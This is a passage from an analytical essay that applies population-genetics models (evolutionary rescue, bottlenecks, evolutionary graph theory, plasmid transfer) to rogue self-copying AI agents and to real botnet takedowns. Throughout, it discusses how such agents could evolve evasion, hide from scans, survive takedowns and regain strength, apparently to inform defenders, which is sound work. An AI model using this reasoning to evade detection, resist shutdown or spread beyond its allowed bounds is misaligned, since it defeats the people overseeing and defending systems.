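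A harsher tool helps mainly against variants that do not exist yet. If it halved the number of residents every generation while carriers still grew by 5%, the chance of rescue for 100,000 agents with no carriers would fall from 63% to 18%, because fewer residents would be left to produce any. With 1 in 10,000 already carriers, it would fall only from 86% to 70%. Orr and Unckless show that existing carriers contribute more than new ones when p₀, the starting fraction of carriers, is greater than u/δ, the mutation rate divided by the residents' rate of decline. If evasion reduced carriers' growth rate before the tool arrived, and new carriers had long been replacing those lost to selection, existing carriers would contribute more whenever that reduction was smaller than δ.

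A rescued population first falls and then recovers. By Orr and Unckless's method, a rescued population that started with 100,000 agents, one of them a carrier, would reach its lowest point after about 66 generations, with around 400 agents left. Defenders would have seen a fall of more than 99%, but about two-thirds of the remaining agents would be carriers.

### Rescue in the laboratory

Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, tested how population size affects whether bacteria survive an antibiotic. They grew small populations of roughly 0.4–1 billion cells in 0.2 milliliters of broth, and large ones of roughly 3–7.5 billion cells in 1.5 milliliters. They then added the antibiotic, streptomycin, at one of four doses and followed the populations for 86 hours. Three of the 47 small populations survived,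 compared with 25 of the 48 large ones. The researchers found resistant cells in the populations that survived but none in those that died out.

The rescue formula predicts a similar pattern. If 6.4% of small populations survive, populations 7.5 times as large should survive 39% of the time, and 52% did. This is only a rough check, because the 6.4% figure is based on three surviving populations and could easily be off by a factor of two.

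In another experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues varied the number of resistant cells already present. They pooled eight populations that had evolved separately for about 100 generations and compared the mixture with populations grown from single cells. The mixed populations contained over ten times as many resistant cells on average. Between 60% and 80% of them survived, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of those grown from single cells.

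Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested the theory more directly in 2009 by exposing yeast to high concentrations of salt. *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, reports that Bell and Gonzalez estimated the share of resistant cells from the U-shaped curve. The estimate agreed with a separate count and correctly predicted the starting population size below which rescue became unlikely. That was about the size at which a population would contain one resistant cell.

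Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less direct. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* points out that estimating the probability of extinction takes many populations, because extinction is a chance event. It also notes that a population's numbers may recover because conditions improved rather than because the population evolved. Defenders who saw a rogue population recover would likewise need to check whether the agents had changed or the defenses had weakened.

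Medicine offers a suggestive comparison. Bell notes that resistance to antibiotics is nearly universal while resistance to vaccines is almost absent, and attributes this mainly to the size of the pathogen population each one faces. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks a pathogen when there are very few copies, whereas doctors prescribe antibiotics after it has multiplied enough to cause symptoms.

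Small populations can be harder to eradicate than medium-sized ones, though. *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) drops the assumption that carriers start out rare. If a resistant type has a slight disadvantage in normal conditions, selection keeps it rare in large populations, but chance can make it common in small ones. The risk of extinction can then be highest at intermediate sizes. The model assumes that mutation, selection and drift have had time to balance, which takes on the order of 1/u generations, or 100,000 in the example above. A rogue population would be far younger than that unless its agents changed much more often. But a small population could still be resistant from the start because its founder happened to be.

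### Do variants arise because they are needed?

The rescue formula assumes that new carriers arise by chance, at the same rate whether or not the population needs them. For bacteria, this assumption has experimental support. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures, exposed them to a virus that kills bacteria, and counted the resistant colonies. A few cultures had very many, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves many resistant descendants. If exposure had caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number. Uecker and colleagues point out that this was effectively a rescue experiment.

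Agents that change their own code to get around an obstacle would break the assumption. The simplest adjustment is a higher u once the decline begins. If each agent had a 1 in 100 chance per generation of finding a heritable way to evade the tool, 100 agents would have the same 63% chance of rescue as 100,000 agents that changed only by accident. This may overstate the danger, since code changes can also damage the agents. Uecker and colleagues report that in models of rescue, a higher mutation rate usually helps, but the benefit can disappear if most changes are harmful or if the stress that raises the mutation rate also makes the population decline quickly.

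Raising u doesn't account for agents sharing a model, because their attempts are then not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model can work out how to evade the tool. If it can, a large population will almost certainly be rescued. But more attempts won't help if it can't, so the chance of rescue stays below about 50% however many agents there are. The formula puts it close to 100% for a large population.

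Rescue may not require a new variant. If every agent can solve the problem when it meets it, the population can recover without any change in its composition. Biologists call this kind of adjustment plasticity. In models that include it, the risk of extinction is generally lower, unless the ability to adjust itself reduces survival or reproduction.

How defenders cause the decline could also matter. Blocking copies and deleting agents can reduce a population's growth rate by the same amount, but blocking copies leaves more agents running that have seen what stopped them. An agent that fails to break into a machine can study the error, as some agents did in the worm experiment of Guan and colleagues. If defenders delete an agent without warning, it learns nothing, and other agents can learn from the deletion only if they notice that it has gone and work out why. No published experiment has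 compared the two methods.

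## Do repeated takedowns weaken selection or strengthen it?

A takedown may remove most of a rogue population, which then regrows from the survivors. Population geneticists call such a sharp, temporary fall in numbers a bottleneck. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes bottlenecks whose survivors are a random subset of the population from those whose survivors share some trait, such as resistance.

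If a cloud company closes a random batch of accounts, an agent's survival depends on luck, so no variant gains on average, but drift becomes stronger. If defenders scan for a known piece of code, agents that have rewritten that code survive more often, so the scan selects for evasion.

### When survival depends on luck

Two agents drawn at random belong to different types with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the variant's share. In the Wright–Fisher model, drift reduces this probability by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. If the population has sizes N₁, N₂ and so on over T generations, the reductions add up, and a constant population with the same total would have size

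N_e = T / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_T)

The long-run effective size is the harmonic mean of the population's size in each generation, so the smallest sizes affect it most. Suppose a takedown leaves ten agents, which then multiply tenfold per generation until the next takedown. The population runs through sizes of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Its long-run effective size is 5/0.11111, or about 45, while its ordinary average is about 22,000. The one generation with ten agents causes 90% of the drift.

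With an effective size (N_e) of 45, selection is weak for advantages below about 1.1%. If the population stayed at 100,000 for another 20 generations before each takedown, N_e would rise to about 225 and the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Defenders would therefore need takedowns to be frequent as well as severe to keep selection weak.

*Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* tested whether a single effective size can represent such swings. In its simulations, a virus population grew from 23 to a million over 13 generations, nine times in a row. The harmonic mean of the population size was 176. A statistical method that assumed a constant population still estimated the selection coefficient accurately, and its estimates of N_e were only slightly too low.

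One takedown can also remove a variant. If B agents survive at random, the probability that none of them carries a variant with share p is (1 − p)^B. A variant carried by 10% of agents vanishes 35% of the time when ten agents survive, but only about 3 times in 100,000 when 100 survive. For a rare variant, the number of carriers matters more than the size of the population. *Some mathematical tools for the Lenski experiment* (2013) considers ten mutant cells in a culture of 500 million that researchers dilute a hundredfold. All ten mutants disappear 90% of the time.

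A takedown can make a rare variant much more common. If only ten of 1,000 agents survive, a variant carried by one agent has a 1% chance of being among them, but if it is, its share jumps from 0.1% to 10%. Selection with s = 5% would need about 97 generations to produce the same increase. A harmful variant carried by one agent has the same chance of such a jump.

What happens next depends on selection between takedowns. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* gives the chance that a variant with n carriers among B survivors eventually takes over, if t generations of growth separate the bottlenecks:

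ρ = (1 − e^(−2nst)) / (1 − e^(−2Bst))

This is Kimura's formula with the number of survivors in place of the population size, and with st in place of s. Suppose one of ten survivors carries the variant and takedowns come every five generations. The variant's chance of taking over is 40% if s is 5%, 15% if s is 1%, and 10% if it has no advantage. So when only ten random copies survive each takedown, chance cancels most of the effect of a 1% advantage, but not of a 5% advantage.

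### Variants that arise between takedowns

A new variant starts as a single agent, and its chance of surviving depends on when it appears. *The Probability That Beneficial Mutations Are Lost in Populations with Periodic Bottlenecks* (Wahl and Gerrish, 2001) calculates the chance of loss in a population that regrows by the same factor after every bottleneck.

Suppose each takedown leaves a fraction D of the agents, and the population then regrows to its old size. Let L = ln(1/D), the amount of regrowth on a logarithmic scale. Residents multiply by 1/D between takedowns, and a variant whose growth rate is higher by a fraction s multiplies by (1/D)^(1+s). After the next takedown, a carrier that came through the last one has left e^(sL) surviving carriers on average, or about 1 + sL. By Haldane's result, its line then has a chance of about 2sL of lasting. If the variant appears only after the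 population has regrown by a factor G, it has less time to multiply and leaves about 1/G as many carriers, so

S ≈ 2sL/G

Each doubling of the population before the variant appears halves its chance.

This version treats growth as smooth. *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* (Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter, 2023) models each cell as dividing at a random moment, which roughly halves a variant's chance of taking over. If 1% of agents survive each takedown and s is 5%, the paper's formula gives a 21% chance to a variant that arises just after a takedown. The chance falls to 11% for a variant that arises after one doubling, 2.3% once the population has regrown tenfold, and 0.2% just before the next takedown. In the Moran model, where the population is steady, the chance was 4.8%.

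Variants that arise early in regrowth are the most likely to last, but few agents exist then to produce them. As G grows, the number of agents rises in proportion to it and each new variant's chance of lasting falls by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. *Evaluating the Impact of Population Bottlenecks in Experimental Evolution*, a follow-up by Wahl and colleagues, found that variants that last are equally likely to have arisen at any time during regrowth. In the example, about 1% of favored variants last.

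The follow-up also covers which severity preserves the most favored variants. For a given peak size, the number that last per takedown is proportional to DL², which is highest when D is e^−2, or about 14% survival. Milder takedowns leave little regrowth in which a better copier could pull ahead, and harsher ones remove too many carriers. Wahl and colleagues put the best range at 10–20% survival.

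Delaney and colleagues dispute this optimum. The earlier work counted successful mutations per bottleneck rather than per hour, and its sampling formula allowed more mutants to survive a bottleneck than had existed before it. When they change both, the hourly rate keeps rising as bottlenecks become milder and more frequent, and is highest when removal is continuous. In their formula, the rate is proportional to L/(1/D − 1). The table shows the results for takedowns that happen whenever the population reaches the same peak size.

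| Agents that survive each takedown | Lasting favored variants per unit of time, compared with continuous removal at the peak size |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

Calendar time matters more to defenders than the number of operations, so this is probably the better guide for them. Random takedowns that leave 1% of agents cut the supply of lasting variants about twentyfold. The smaller population explains only part of that drop, since it still averages 21% of its peak. Delaney and colleagues also find an intermediate optimum, at about 20% survival, when takedowns come on fixed dates instead.

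### Harsh dilution in bacteria

These calculations matter most when favored variants are rare. If a population produces them constantly, it can lose many and still have others. A takedown may even speed up evolution because the survivors make so many copies afterward.

Izutsu and colleagues simulated both situations with populations that regrew to 500 million cells after each dilution. When a beneficial mutation arose only once in 200 cycles, eightfold dilutions gave the largest fitness gains, close to Wahl's prediction. With the mutation rate estimated from Lenski's long-term experiment, or about 850 beneficial mutations per cycle, hundredfold dilutions gave the largest gains over 150 cycles.

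They then grew 48 populations of *E. coli* for 150 days, diluting each 2-, 8-, 100- or 1,000-fold every day. All regrew to the same size, so those diluted 1,000-fold went through about 1,500 generations and those diluted twofold only 150. Each population began as an equal mix of two strains that differed in a harmless marker, and a lasting shift in their ratio showed that a beneficial mutation was spreading. The shifts came earlier under harsher dilution, and fitness rose more with 100- and 1,000-fold dilutions than with eightfold ones. The comparison with twofold dilution is less clear, because that treatment favored different traits.

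The bacteria hardly die between dilutions, so a full culture nearly stops evolving until the researchers dilute it again. Agents in a full rogue population would still replace one another as hosts failed or defenders deleted them, so a takedown would speed up their copying less than a dilution speeds up the bacteria's. The experiment also didn't test very small numbers of survivors, since even the harshest dilution left more than 100,000 cells. Izutsu and colleagues note that when researchers repeatedly reduce a population to a single cell, selection can remove little except lethal mutations, and fitness declines.

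### When some variants are harder to find

Suppose a takedown leaves 2% of a hidden variant's agents running, but only 0.5% of the rest. The variant's odds then rise by a factor of 0.02/0.005, or 4. Ordinary selection with s = 5% would take 28 generations to do that. Five such takedowns would multiply the odds by 1,024, enough to turn one agent in 1,000 into a slight majority. Only the ratio of the survival rates affects the change in odds, so a milder takedown that left 80% of the variant's agents and 20% of the rest running would also multiply the odds by 4.

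Hiding may slow an agent's copying, though. If the hidden variant leaves 5% fewer copies per generation than the residents, it loses the fourfold gain from a takedown in about 27 generations. Takedowns every 100 generations would leave it rare, while takedowns every ten generations would more than double its odds from one takedown to the next.

A selective takedown also leaves fewer agents, so it adds drift. The next table uses the same survival rates and assumes that 1% of agents carry the variant before the takedown.

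| Agents before | Carriers before | Carriers expected to survive | Others expected to survive | Chance that no carrier survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 495 | practically 0 |

With 1,000 agents, the outcome depends mostly on luck. The variant usually disappears, but if one carrier survives, it typically makes up about a sixth of the remaining population. With 100,000 agents, selection outweighs luck, and the variant's share reliably rises from 1% to around 4%.

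The more selective a takedown is, the fewer carriers need to survive for selection to outweigh chance. If *a* carriers and *b* non-carriers survive, chance typically shifts the log odds by about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). A fourfold difference in survival shifts them by 1.4, which exceeds the effect of chance even when only a few carriers survive. For a 5% difference to exceed it, about 400 carriers would need to survive.

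Strong selection can carry a rare variant through a very narrow bottleneck, as happened in a bacterium that colonizes squid. According to *Host-selected mutations converging on a global regulator drive an adaptive leap*, only about ten cells start each colony. The researchers estimated that a culture of 240 million cells would contain about 325 mutations altering the regulator gene binK. If the ten cells were a random sample of the culture, at most one squid in thousands would receive a binK mutant. These mutants got through anyway, so the squid must have strongly favored them.

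### What botnet takedowns left behind

The closest real cases involve botnets, networks of hijacked devices that carry out their operators' orders. New versions of the code are usually written by people rather than by the infected devices, so a takedown selects among versions mainly by affecting which ones the operators keep, change or abandon.

Police took the Emotet botnet offline in January 2021, and it returned that November. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) reports about 130,000 infected machines between the botnet's return and early March 2022, compared with more than 1.6 million before the takedown. These running totals exaggerate the gap because they cover periods of different length, so daily counts are a fairer comparison. Black Lotus Labs had seen about 40,000 machines a day in its earlier tracking. In March 2022 the daily count fell suddenly to 2,855, and it had recovered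 to 6,435 when the lab published its findings.

Emotet restarted from an altered version of stored code, not from a few infected machines that the police had missed. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) reports that machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot, began downloading Emotet's code. Intel 471, a security company, traced the new loader, the program that installs the malware, to code from December 2020 to January 2021, but with a different encryption scheme. The takedown may not have prompted this change, and the new encryption is not evidence that Emotet had become harder to remove.

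Kimwolf, which runs mostly on cheap Android TV boxes, went through both kinds of recovery. The network company Lumen began blocking its command servers in October 2025, when the botnet had about 800,000 devices. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored service within hours. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* reports that the botnet had taken over more than 2 million devices by January. Blocking servers did not force the operators to replace the code on the devices, because they could move to new servers.

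In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, the related Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices. They seized domains and servers, and the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* gives no count of infected devices afterwards. By then, an altered version of Kimwolf had been active for a month. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that the new version finds its command server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, which no registrar can seize, and falls back on the anonymous Tor network. This resembles evolutionary rescue in which carriers of a helpful trait exist before the pressure begins. The seizure may have favored the new version over the old one, but nobody can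 say by how much without counts of each. Nor is it clear whether the same people wrote both.

Reports of attacks can't fill that gap. *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками*, published by the Russian site CNews in June 2026, reported that the operation had not reduced floods of malicious traffic in Russia. The figures come from StormWall, which sells protection against such attacks, and other botnets could have launched the attacks it counted. A takedown aimed at one botnet can make room for its rivals. A Lumen engineer told CyberScoop that this happened when police seized an earlier botnet, Rapper Bot.

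Sality may be a closer parallel to a rogue population, because its infected computers passed messages among themselves and needed no central server. It had been active since at least 2003 when authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it in August 2026, using its own network to cut off more than 15,000 computers (Martin 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Cutting off a computer does not remove the infection, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and repairing the machines as the longer task. An agent that runs its own model could keep copying itself after losing contact with every other agent, so defenders would have to delete it or take away its host.

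### What complete removal changes

If no agent survives, drift and selection both stop, and the variants' accumulated improvements are lost. But a takedown that removes 99.9% of 100,000 agents leaves 100. If those doubled every generation, the population would be back to its old size after ten generations, possibly with a larger share of evasive variants.

If agents survive independently, the chance that none survives is about e^(−m), where m is the expected number of survivors. For a 95% chance of complete removal, m must be about 0.05. In a population of 1,000, each agent's chance of surviving can therefore average at most 1 in 20,000. In a population of 100,000, the limit is 1 in 2 million. If one variant is much better at hiding, its survival rate may determine whether any agents survive, even if it barely changes the average survival rate.

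Stored copies are a separate problem. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes an exposed server with the Moobot botnet's source code and records of active attacks, more than two years after a court-authorized disruption. New infections can also come from outside the population. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs on Security, 2026) describes a botnet of TV boxes on which the manufacturer had installed the malware before sale, so cleaning every box in use would not have stopped new ones from joining.

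If rogue agents run open-weight models, the weights would remain available even after every agent was removed. But the removal would erase the prompts, notes and code that set successful variants apart, unless someone had saved them. Agents released from an old backup would have to acquire those improvements again, while agents released from a recent copy would keep nearly all of them.

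## Does the network of hosts help or hinder a favored variant?

The models so far let a copy land on any host, but real agents can copy themselves only to machines they can reach, such as those on the same office network. Evolutionary graph theory, which Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak introduced in 2005, puts one agent on each node of a network and lets it copy itself only along the links.

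In the basic version, one agent copies itself at each step, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces the agent on a randomly chosen neighboring host. If every host is linked to every other, this is the Moran model. A single carrier with relative fitness r = 1 + s takes over a large population with probability 1 − 1/r, or 9.1% when r is 1.1.

Many other networks give exactly the same chance of takeover. If every host has the same number of links, a carrier is r times as likely to overwrite a neighboring resident as the resident is to overwrite the carrier. The number of carriers is therefore r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, wherever the carriers are, and this ratio determines the chance of takeover. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* gives this explanation of the isothermal theorem, which covers any network where all hosts are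 equally likely to be overwritten. Examples include a ring, a grid that wraps around at its borders, and a fully connected network.

The theorem does not cover how long a sweep takes. On a ring, the carriers form a single block that can grow only at its two ends. With r = 1.1, the block gains about one host every ten generations, so it takes roughly 10,000 generations to fill a ring of 1,000 hosts. In a fully connected network of the same size, the sweep takes about 145 generations.

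### Why a star can double the odds

In a star, one central host is linked to every outer host, and the outer hosts are not linked to each other. Nearly every copy comes from an outer host and lands on the center, so new copies keep replacing the agent there. If a share x of the outer hosts carries the variant, the odds that the center carries it at a given moment are rx/(1 − x).

Occasionally the center copies itself outward. If it carries the variant, it does so r times as often as a resident would, and it gains an outer host with probability 1 − x. If it holds a resident, the variant loses an outer host with probability x. The ratio of gains to losses is

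[rx/(1 − x)] × [r(1 − x)/x] = r²

In a large star network, a better copier has an advantage both in reaching the center and in spreading from it, so its chance of taking over is 1 − 1/r². When r is 1.1, that chance is 17%, compared with 9% in a fully connected network.

The star is an amplifier of selection. *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* defines an amplifier as a structure that makes beneficial variants more likely to reach fixation, and harmful ones less likely, than in a fully connected network. A suppressor does the opposite, and an extreme example is a chain in which each agent can copy itself only to the next host and nothing overwrites the first. Descendants of the first agent eventually fill the chain, so a new variant takes over only if it arises in the first host. With N hosts, the chance of that is 1/N, however good the variant is.

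### Copying first or removal first

The star's advantage depends on whether copying or removal happens first. In the basic version, an agent copies itself, and the copy replaces the agent on the host where it lands. In the alternative, an agent disappears, and its neighbors compete to fill the gap. Only the center can refill an empty outer host, so fitness makes no difference there. The next table compares the two versions for a center with 100 outer hosts.

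| Chance of takeover | Copying first | Removal first |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage, starts at the center | 0.01% | 50% |
| No advantage, starts on an outer host | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% advantage, starts on a random host | 17% | about 1.1% |

When removal comes first, a 10% advantage barely helps a variant, because the outcome depends mainly on which variant occupies the center. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015, *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*) prove that the isothermal theorem then holds only for variants that differ in how quickly they are removed, not in how quickly they copy. According to *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation* (2019), the theorem still holds approximately for small copying advantages, and amplifiers are rare when removal comes first.

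A model with removal first probably better describes a full rogue population in which agents cannot evict one another, as with types A and B in the earlier example. If agents can evict rivals from a machine, a model with copying first may be more accurate.

Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2020), in *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*, avoid the choice by putting a whole well-mixed group on each node and treating movement between groups, which they assume is rare, as separate from copying and removal. In their star, the outcome depends on α, the rate at which an agent in an outer group moves to the center divided by the rate at which a central agent moves to any one outer group. The next table applies their formula to 100 groups, one of which already consists entirely of carriers. The middle column assumes that a carrier group is 10% better at converting a resident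 group than a resident group is at converting a carrier group. In the last column, each group has 20 agents and the variant has a 5% advantage per agent.

| α | Groups 10% better at converting others | Groups of 20, s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 17% | 97% |
| 10 | 16% | 96% |
| 1 | 9% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 42% |

The star amplifies selection when movement is mainly inward and suppresses it when movement is mainly outward. The two rules for single agents correspond to the extreme values of α, 99 and 1/99. If α is 1, the star makes no difference. More generally, Marrec and colleagues show that a network leaves the chance of takeover unchanged if and only if the total rate of movement out of each group equals the total rate into it.

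The figures in the last column are higher because small advantages add up within a group. By Kimura's formula, a carrier that enters a group of 20 residents is 7.4 times (e²) as likely to take it over as a resident that enters a group of 20 carriers. An advantage of only 0.24% per agent would make this ratio 1.1.

### Where variants arise

The 17% figure also assumes that a new variant is equally likely to arise on any host. That assumption fits agents that edit their own code while running. But if variants arise through copying errors, they start wherever copies land, which in the copying-first star is nearly always the center. There, a copy from an outer host overwrites them almost immediately.

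With 100 hosts, a variant with a 10% advantage would take over only about 0.4% of the time. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* classifies the star in this case as a suppressor of fixation instead of an amplifier.

Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time*, checked all 11,117 connected networks of eight hosts with two-way links, using r = 1.1. When variants arose through copying, no network gave a higher chance of takeover or a faster takeover than the fully connected one. When variants arose on random hosts, the star gave the highest chance of takeover, but takeover was still fastest on the fully connected network.

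### The price of amplification

A sweep through a star is slow because an outer host can change only when the center copies itself, which happens about once per generation. With r = 1.1, a sweep through 100 fully connected hosts takes about 97 generations. A sweep through a star of the same size takes roughly N ln(N)/(r − 1), or about 4,500 generations, by the argument that gave the ratio r². Tkadlec and colleagues prove that the time grows in this way, as N² log N copying steps in a star compared with N log N in a fully connected network.

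Whether amplification is worth the delay depends on how often variants arise. Marcus Frean, Paul Rainey and Arne Traulsen proposed combining the two waits into an effective rate of evolution,

1/(t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is the average wait for a variant that will take over and t₂ is the time its sweep takes. The next table applies this to 100 agents and r = 1.1, using the rough sweep times above and letting variants arise on any host.

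| Chance per agent and generation of a favored variant | Fully connected: t₁ + t₂ | Star: t₁ + t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 110,000 generations | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 210 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 4,600 |

The star is faster only when favored variants are very rare. Agents that looked for improvements would evolve much faster in a fully connected network than in a star. Tkadlec and colleagues reach the same conclusion with more exact calculations for the same population size and advantage. They find that evolution is fastest in the fully connected network when favored variants are more common than about 1 in 1,000, and fastest in the star when they are rarer than about 3 in a million.

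At rates between those two, the star and full connection are both outperformed by a design that divides the hosts into a large group and a smaller one and links every host in one to every host in the other. The smaller group acts as many centers working in parallel, which avoids the slowness caused by the star's single center. As the population becomes very large, the chance of takeover approaches the star's, while the sweep can take only slightly longer than with full connection.

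*Experimental evidence that metapopulation structure can accelerate adaptive evolution* describes an early laboratory test of these ideas, which tracked an antibiotic-resistant mutant as it spread through bacterial populations connected in star-like and other patterns. Resistance gives a large advantage under antibiotic treatment, so the results may not apply to advantages of a few percent.

### Separate networks that defenders clear

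Most hosts belong to company or home networks, and agents would probably copy themselves within a network far more often than between networks. If movement between networks is equally likely in both directions, this has almost no effect on a favored variant's chance of takeover. Michael Whitlock's 2003 formula, which Discover's *Selection in structured populations* quotes, helps explain why. For agents, which inherit from one parent, it becomes

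S ≈ 2s(1 − F_ST)N_e/N

F_ST measures how much the mix of types differs between networks. It is 0 if all networks have the same mix and 1 if each contains only one type. Selection weakens as F_ST rises, because a carrier surrounded by other carriers has no resident to outcompete. Drift also weakens, because random replacement within a uniform network changes nothing. In the symmetric case N_e is N/(1 − F_ST) and the two effects cancel, so the probability that a single new favored variant takes over is Haldane's 2s, as in an undivided population.

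The cancellation fails if defenders sometimes clear a whole network and agents from elsewhere later refill it. *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population* (Barton, 1993) calculates how much this reduces a favored variant's chance of taking over. Suppose each network holds 20 agents and is cleared on average once in 1,000 generations, each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per generation of moving to another network, and s is 5%. Without the clearances, a new variant has about a 10% chance of taking over. With them, the chance is 6.9% if the 20 newcomers come independently from many networks, but 1.9% if a single agent gets in and its copies fill the network.

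When newcomers arrive from many networks, they compete with one another, which gives selection another opportunity to act. Barton shows that clearances then can never reduce a favored variant's chance by more than half. A single founder has no competitors, and the reduction has no such limit. Clearances also reduce the chance proportionally more when the variant's advantage is small. In the single-founder example, halving s to 2.5% cuts the chance from 1.9% to 0.7%.

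A worm that has to break into each network would probably resemble the single-founder case. Clearing networks one at a time would then make it harder for slightly better copiers to spread, even if the total number of agents barely changed. Barton's model assumes that agents refill a cleared network immediately, so it leaves out the direct benefit of having fewer agents.

### Waves and lucky pioneers

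If agents copy themselves only to nearby networks, a favored variant spreads outward as a traveling wave. Fisher worked out its speed in 1937. When local populations are large, the wave advances by about σ√(2s) per generation, where σ is the typical distance along a line between a parent and its copy. At s = 5%, the wave advances by about a third of σ per generation.

In a chain of 1,000 networks with 20 agents each, where a copy typically lands one network away, the wave would need about 3,200 generations to get from one end to the other. A sweep among 20,000 well-mixed agents would take about 400. Doubling s would make the wave only 41% faster, but it would halve the time of the well-mixed sweep. The delay applies only where firewalls, or passwords the agents don't have, keep copying local, because an agent that could attack any address on the internet would not have to spread from one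 network to the next.

A variant can also spread with the edge of an expanding population even if it has no replication advantage. Agents at the edge can reach free hosts, so their descendants fill the new territory, while agents farther back have no free hosts within reach. Only a few agents, determined by chance, produce the next generations at the edge. Biologists call this gene surfing.

Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, observed this drift in two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the color of a fluorescent protein. They mixed the strains in equal numbers, placed a drop of about a million cells on a plate of nutrient gel, and watched the colony grow for four days. The center stayed finely speckled with both colors. Farther out, each color formed solid patches, and a few of these widened into wedges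 that reached the edge. Cells from the wedges grew no better than the original strain.

Hallatschek and colleagues calculated that only a band about 0.07 millimeters wide at the colony's edge was still growing. Drift would normally be negligible with a million founders, but far fewer cells than that contributed to further expansion. In another colony, started from about 1,000 cells with one color making up only 5%, two patches of the rare color still reached the edge. Yeast colonies also formed wedges, but more of them and with straighter borders.

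In a round colony, the edge keeps getting longer. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (2008) shows that this eventually stops the remaining wedges from squeezing one another out, so several types can survive in different places.

Rogue agents could show a stronger version of the same effect, because one break-in may open an entire network. If the first agent into a company with 500 vulnerable machines carries a variant that slightly hinders replication, its copies could still occupy all 500 before a competitor arrives. Finding the variant on every machine there would show only that its carrier got in first. Finding it repeatedly in networks that different agents had entered independently would be much better evidence that it copies better.

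### Hosts that do the thinking for others

In Guan and colleagues' worm, copies on weak devices rely on a language model running on another infected machine with a graphics processor (GPU). The experiment did not measure selection, so we can only infer how this design affects competing variants.

A host's reproductive value measures how much an agent there contributes to the distant future of the population. Allen and McAvoy (2018), in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, prove that this value is proportional to the chance that a variant with no advantage reaches fixation if it arises on that host. The 50% and 0.5% in the star table differ because the hosts have different reproductive values.

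Suppose that ten GPU hosts each support nine weak devices, and that a weak copy stops working when its GPU host is lost. If weak copies never infect another GPU host, all their lineages eventually die out. A variant with no advantage then has a 10% chance of takeover if it arises on a GPU host and none if it arises on a weak device. The population drifts as if it had ten agents, even though 100 are running, and selection is weak for any advantage below about 5%, instead of about 0.5%.

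This is an extreme case. In the worm's design, copies on weak devices also attack other machines, so some of their descendants could end up on GPU hosts. The more often that happens, the less the GPU hosts would dominate.

An edit to the code on a weak device affects one agent and any copies that inherit it, while an edit to the model on a GPU host could change the behavior of all ten agents that use it. A favorable edit to the model would start with ten carriers, but defenders could remove it from all of them by finding one machine.

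By analogy with the model of Marrec and colleagues, GPU hosts would hinder favored variants if they mostly sent copies out and rarely received them from weak devices. They would help if copies from many weak devices competed to occupy each new GPU host, because a better copier would then have an advantage both in reaching the host and in spreading from it. Researchers could use records of which machine infected each GPU host to tell which case is closer to what happens.

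## Can replication-favoring code spread between unrelated agents?

In the models so far, an agent gets a variant only from its parent or by making the same change itself. But agents can send each other files. If one agent shares a script and an unrelated agent installs it, the script has spread even though the first agent made no copy of itself. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, and they have studied it most closely in plasmids. A plasmid is usually a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, separately from the chromosome. Some plasmids can also pass a copy to a neighboring cell, related or not. Many carry genes for antibiotic resistance, so researchers have measured and modeled them for decades.

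### Cost, transfer and loss

The standard model comes from Stewart and Levin (1977), in *The Population Biology of Bacterial Plasmids*. In a simplified version, where p is the share of agents that carry a piece of code,

dp/dt = (T − c)p(1 − p) − Lp

T is the transfer rate, the number of new carriers each carrier makes per generation by passing on the code when the code is rare. c is the fraction by which the code reduces a carrier's surviving copies. L is the share of carriers that lose the code each generation, for instance because a copy deletes files it doesn't recognize. Transfer needs a carrier and a non-carrier to meet, so it depends on p(1 − p), just as selection does. The first term is therefore the replicator equation with T − c in place of s.

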